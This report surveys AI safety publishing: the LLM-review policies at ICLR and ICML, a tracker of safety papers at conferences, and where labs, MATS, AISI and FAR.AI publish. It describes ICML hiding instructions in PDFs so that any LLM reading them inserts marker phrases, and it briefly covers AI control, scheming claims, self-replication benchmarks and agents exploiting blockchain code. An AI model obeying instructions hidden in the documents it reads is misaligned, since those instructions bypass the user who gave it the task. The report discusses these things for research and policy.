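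ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of low quality. This was a sensible use of imperfect tools, because a person still had to read the review. ICLR said that making its reviews public let the community see problems "only visible at scale".

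### ICML's rules and penalties for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For the 2026 main track, it offered two policies. One prohibited LLMs entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the ban for their paper, but any of them who reviewed then had to accept it too. They did so for 29% of main-track papers.

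ICML's organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each PDF that told any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. If both appeared, a person checked the review for an innocent explanation, such as the reviewer pointing out the hidden text.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the trap had caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers deleted those reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

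The trap was much better at avoiding false accusations than at catching offenders. It worked mainly on reviewers who gave an LLM the PDF and copied its answer, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. It caught about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In Dudík's survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and Pangram classified only about half of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The true rate of rule-breaking is uncertain but was almost certainly many times what the trap found.

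The permissive policy did not solve the problem either. Among reviewers allowed limited help, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Some reviewers blamed their workload, and others were unsure where the limits were.

Outsiders could not have run ICML's check, because it depended on altering the PDFs before reviewers received them. They also can't fully audit the results, because ICML publishes reviews of rejected papers only when the authors agree, and it deleted the reviews it caught. ICLR's openness gave outsiders more to examine and made a broad check possible, but that check was uncertain, whereas ICML's organisers could prove individual violations.

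ICML rejected a paper if the author named as its reviewer had broken the ban, so co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their paper. Another 108 offenders were not the named reviewer on any active submission, so no papers were rejected because of them. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy may even lose every paper they co-authored. The lie-detection team should therefore name a reviewer who has time to do the work, and make sure that person knows which policy applies.

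## Which alignment organisations publish at the conferences, and which publish elsewhere

Safety research has grown from almost nothing to about a twelfth of the papers the conferences accept. A public tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort them by title and abstract into safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety research over the whole period.

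| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The three conferences have similar shares, so these figures give a safety researcher no reason to prefer one of them.

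Some of the growth may come from changes in how researchers describe their work. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so it could count a robustness paper as safety research if it mentions the dangers of advanced AI, but not count a 2019 paper that described the same experiment differently. Safety research is also hard to separate from reliability research. Still, it is hard to explain a hundredfold rise by wording alone.

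Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). These four make up nearly three-quarters of the safety papers. Only nine papers are about AI control, which means using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Five are about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the result. Three are about biological risk, and two are about AI welfare.

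The tracker gives each paper a single subject, which makes small categories look smaller than they are. A control paper about monitoring an AI agent could easily be counted among the 53 papers on monitoring. The tracker also leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, so a subject that is rare here may be common elsewhere.

### Who writes the papers

For about 2,300 of the safety papers, the tracker also searched the full text for known safety organisations, training programs and funders named on the first page or in the acknowledgments. A language model then checked the matches and chose the organisation that had led the work.

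MATS, a research fellowship for people entering the field, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. Among companies, Google DeepMind had at least one author on the most papers, with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

Suppose a MATS fellow leads the lie-detection paper and a Google DeepMind researcher supervises it. The first count includes the paper only under MATS, while the second includes it under both organisations. Company researchers supervise many outside projects, so the second count shows how widely they are involved, but the first better indicates who did most of the work.

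The first count also favours MATS and Mila. A fellowship can count as the leading organisation even if the authors mention it only in their acknowledgments, whereas a company counts only if its own staff led the paper. The model also credited Mila with papers that its members had only co-written or supervised. Safety is a small part of Mila's research, which included 82 papers on all subjects at ICML in 2026 (Mila, 2026).

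Most safety papers have no link to any of the organisations or funders on the tracker's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could search (16%) had one, compared with roughly a third in earlier years. The tracker misses about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change this result. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a separate count of safety articles, ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford highest. Specialist alignment organisations therefore write only a minority of the safety research at these conferences, and their share is shrinking even as they publish more.

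Funding is more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

### MATS and the conference calendar

Fellows at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London. The summer 2026 program was the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Some fellows joined research groups at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the nonprofit Redwood Research. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one.

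By August 2026, MATS had trained more than 527 researchers, who had produced over 200 papers. Its research list gives authors and dates but not venues, so it doesn't show how many papers appeared at each conference or in workshops. The tracker's 48 papers are less than a quarter of the total, which suggests that most MATS research appears outside the main conferences. The main conferences' true share is probably somewhat higher, because the tracker's count excludes papers that another organisation led.

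Individual MATS cohorts have published in both workshops and main tracks. MATS reports that members of its summer 2024 cohort had a paper on manipulative language models at NeurIPS workshops, and that others contributed to a best paper at ICML 2024. Fellows also publish at other conferences. Nina Panickssery, from the 2023 cohort, won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2024. The theory track's work is meant for alignment theorists and company research teams as well as academic venues.

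Conference deadlines shape some MATS fellows' plans. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes the NeurIPS deadline of 22 May and an ICML workshop deadline a week later as important milestones. The 2026 programs also ended at times convenient for conference deadlines.

| MATS program | End | Next paper deadline | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026 | 28 March (symposium) | NeurIPS, 6 May | 39 days |
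| Summer 2026 | August | ICLR, 25 September | About four weeks or more |
| Autumn 2026 | 4 December | ICML, 22 January | 49 days |

MATS may have chosen these dates with the conferences in mind, but that is only a guess. The deadlines are never more than five months apart, so a program ending in any month would have one soon afterwards.

MATS's research list has 13 papers dated between 25 September, the day of ICLR's deadline, and 19 October, but only three between then and early December. This is weak evidence that the papers were submitted to ICLR. Authors who submit there and then post a preprint would produce that pattern, but so would fellows who finish writing after a summer program, whatever their plans for the paper.

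Many MATS projects take longer than the program itself. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that 12 of 87 fellows from winter 2026 had a publication about six months after finishing. Among fellows who had stayed for the extension after summer 2025, 47 of 75 had one. One winter 2026 project, which tested whether models notice when a safety system has altered their actions, was presented at the March symposium but became a paper only in October. For many fellows, the relevant conference deadline probably falls during the extension.

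### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish on their own websites as well as at conferences. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke counted 86 posts on Anthropic's main site from 2021 to 2025, 59 on OpenAI's from 2016 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. These numbers don't measure research effort, because a company blog post and an indexed academic paper can represent very different amounts of work.

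Anthropic also runs a separate blog for alignment research. Finke's count missed posts that appeared only there, which weakens his finding that safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen. Anthropic's researchers also use conferences to discuss work published elsewhere. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), an attendee's blog post about the conference, highlights a talk there by Chris Olah on the company's interpretability research.

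A joint project by MATS and Anthropic's fellowship shows why a company might prefer to publish on its own site. Winnie Xiao and colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal money through flaws in blockchain programs. Xiao presented the project at MATS's symposium in August 2025, and the results came out on 1 December. On programs that criminals had attacked after the models' training data ended, the agents found exploits worth $4.6 million. People defending such software can use such results immediately, and the results soon become outdated as models improve.

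Of the three companies' owners, Google publishes the most at conferences. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) announced more than 130 accepted papers, six position papers and participation in 27 workshops. These figures cover all of Google and every subject, so they don't show how much of Google DeepMind's safety research is published. Finke says safety researchers there have complained that it is harder to get resources or permission to publish, but his account is second-hand and gives no details.

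Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies including OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee also said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

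A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company held claims about AI's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from former staff and don't establish how many papers OpenAI blocked. If they are right, the papers OpenAI sends to conferences give too favourable a picture of AI, and peer review can't correct it because reviewers never see the blocked papers. The tracker's count of 74 can't show whether the accounts are right, because it includes papers from before the restrictions.

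### The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes heavily at conferences. AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at that conference, several with outside partners. In one, AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI found that removing harmful material from training data could be ten times more effective than later defences at resisting attempts to retrain a model for harm. Another paper reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that popular ones often don't reliably measure what they are supposed to.

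AISI also presented RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that tests abilities a model would need to copy itself, such as acquiring money or computing power. AISI helped run a workshop on evaluation and joined a panel on agent safety, but it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on its own site. Submitting technical studies for peer review and publishing broader reports itself makes sense for a government body, which needs researchers to trust its methods and officials to read its findings.

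FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, also publishes at the conferences. Its founder, Adam Gleave, co-wrote *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the ICML 2026 study of lie detectors. But he told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter, which reduces the incentive to publish at conferences.

### The case for publishing at conferences

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities should publish at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer's summary, when Krueger asked why they didn't, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

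Krueger answered that strangers might have useful expertise, and that researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone who knew how. He suspected that the real problem was incentives, and suggested funders pay only for work that outsiders could read and use. He added that groups that don't publish face less competition, because newcomers have to approach them to learn about the work.

That last point is weak when anyone can read the work on a public forum. The funding proposal is more practical, because one foundation funds so much of the field that a change in its grant conditions could alter what many groups publish.

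Other critics worry that safety researchers talk mainly to each other. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and then rediscover existing methods. Other researchers, in a paper quoted by Transformer, warn that most claims about AI "scheming" come from a small, overlapping set of authors, who may see what they expect to see. They compare this with ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour.

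Conference reviewers are well placed to notice that a method already exists, but they are less likely to correct the field's priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers for it. But interpretability is the largest safety subject at the conferences too, so peer review has not prevented the field from concentrating on it.

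Papers published at ICML don't reach every relevant community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses links among more than 6,000 papers and describes safety and AI ethics as parallel fields with little exchange between them. A safety researcher who wants fairness specialists to read their work might do better at FAccT.

Another argument for going to machine learning conferences circulated among safety researchers in 2024 and applies even to people with no paper to present. A visitor can skim titles and then abstracts to narrow a session of 600 posters to perhaps 15 worth visiting. Authors at their posters will often explain a hidden assumption in seconds or describe experiments that failed. The 2024 advice also included a personal guess that conferences offer two or three times as much relevant work on present-day AI systems as the safety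 forums do.

Sceptics replied that most conference papers aren't worth searching for and lag behind what companies know internally. They saw more value in meeting people, which conferences also make possible. The organisers of a safety meet-up at ICLR reported that their earlier events at all three conferences had drawn 150 to 300 people.

### The case against, and what preprints solve

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, objects to how long conferences take to review papers. He told the publication Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. NeurIPS took more than four months to decide on submissions in 2026.

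A preprint removes most of that delay, because all three conferences let authors post one before they submit. The lie-detection team could release its paper in September, discuss it on a forum the same week and still send it to ICLR. Readers would have the result at once and the reviewers' criticism later, so some would act on the paper before anyone had checked it independently.

A preprint still takes time to write. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a theory nonprofit, told Transformer that someone expecting human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Some forum users similarly objected to Krueger that, for certain projects, preparing a conference paper could halve the research a person gets done or push them towards questions that reviewers prefer.

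Krueger's defenders answered that authors do the work of publishing while other people get most of the benefit, so authors will tend to publish too little. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on researchers' own judgement of whether a paper is worth writing, but it doesn't show that the benefit of any particular paper justifies the work. A short preprint may be the best compromise for a team that can't spare weeks to satisfy reviewers, since it gives outsiders something clear to read and cite.

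Reviewing is also unreliable, as the AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML showed. Reviewers have a heavy workload. ICLR based its 2026 decisions on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four each. Forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum offer detailed public discussion within days, often from people who know the subject better than a randomly assigned reviewer.

A technical forum post may attract no expert readers, while a conference at least assigns several people to read each paper that goes to full review. The Alignment Forum also restricts membership to people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. That may keep discussion focused, but it makes the forum a poor place to find critics who don't share its members' assumptions.

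Krueger has also warned that some established academics read LessWrong posts and conclude that the writers are overconfident beginners. A forum post is a good way to get quick comments on an early idea from people who already take the problem seriously, but to persuade a sceptical machine learning professor, the lie-detection team will need a paper that compares its method with existing ones, whether or not a conference has accepted it.
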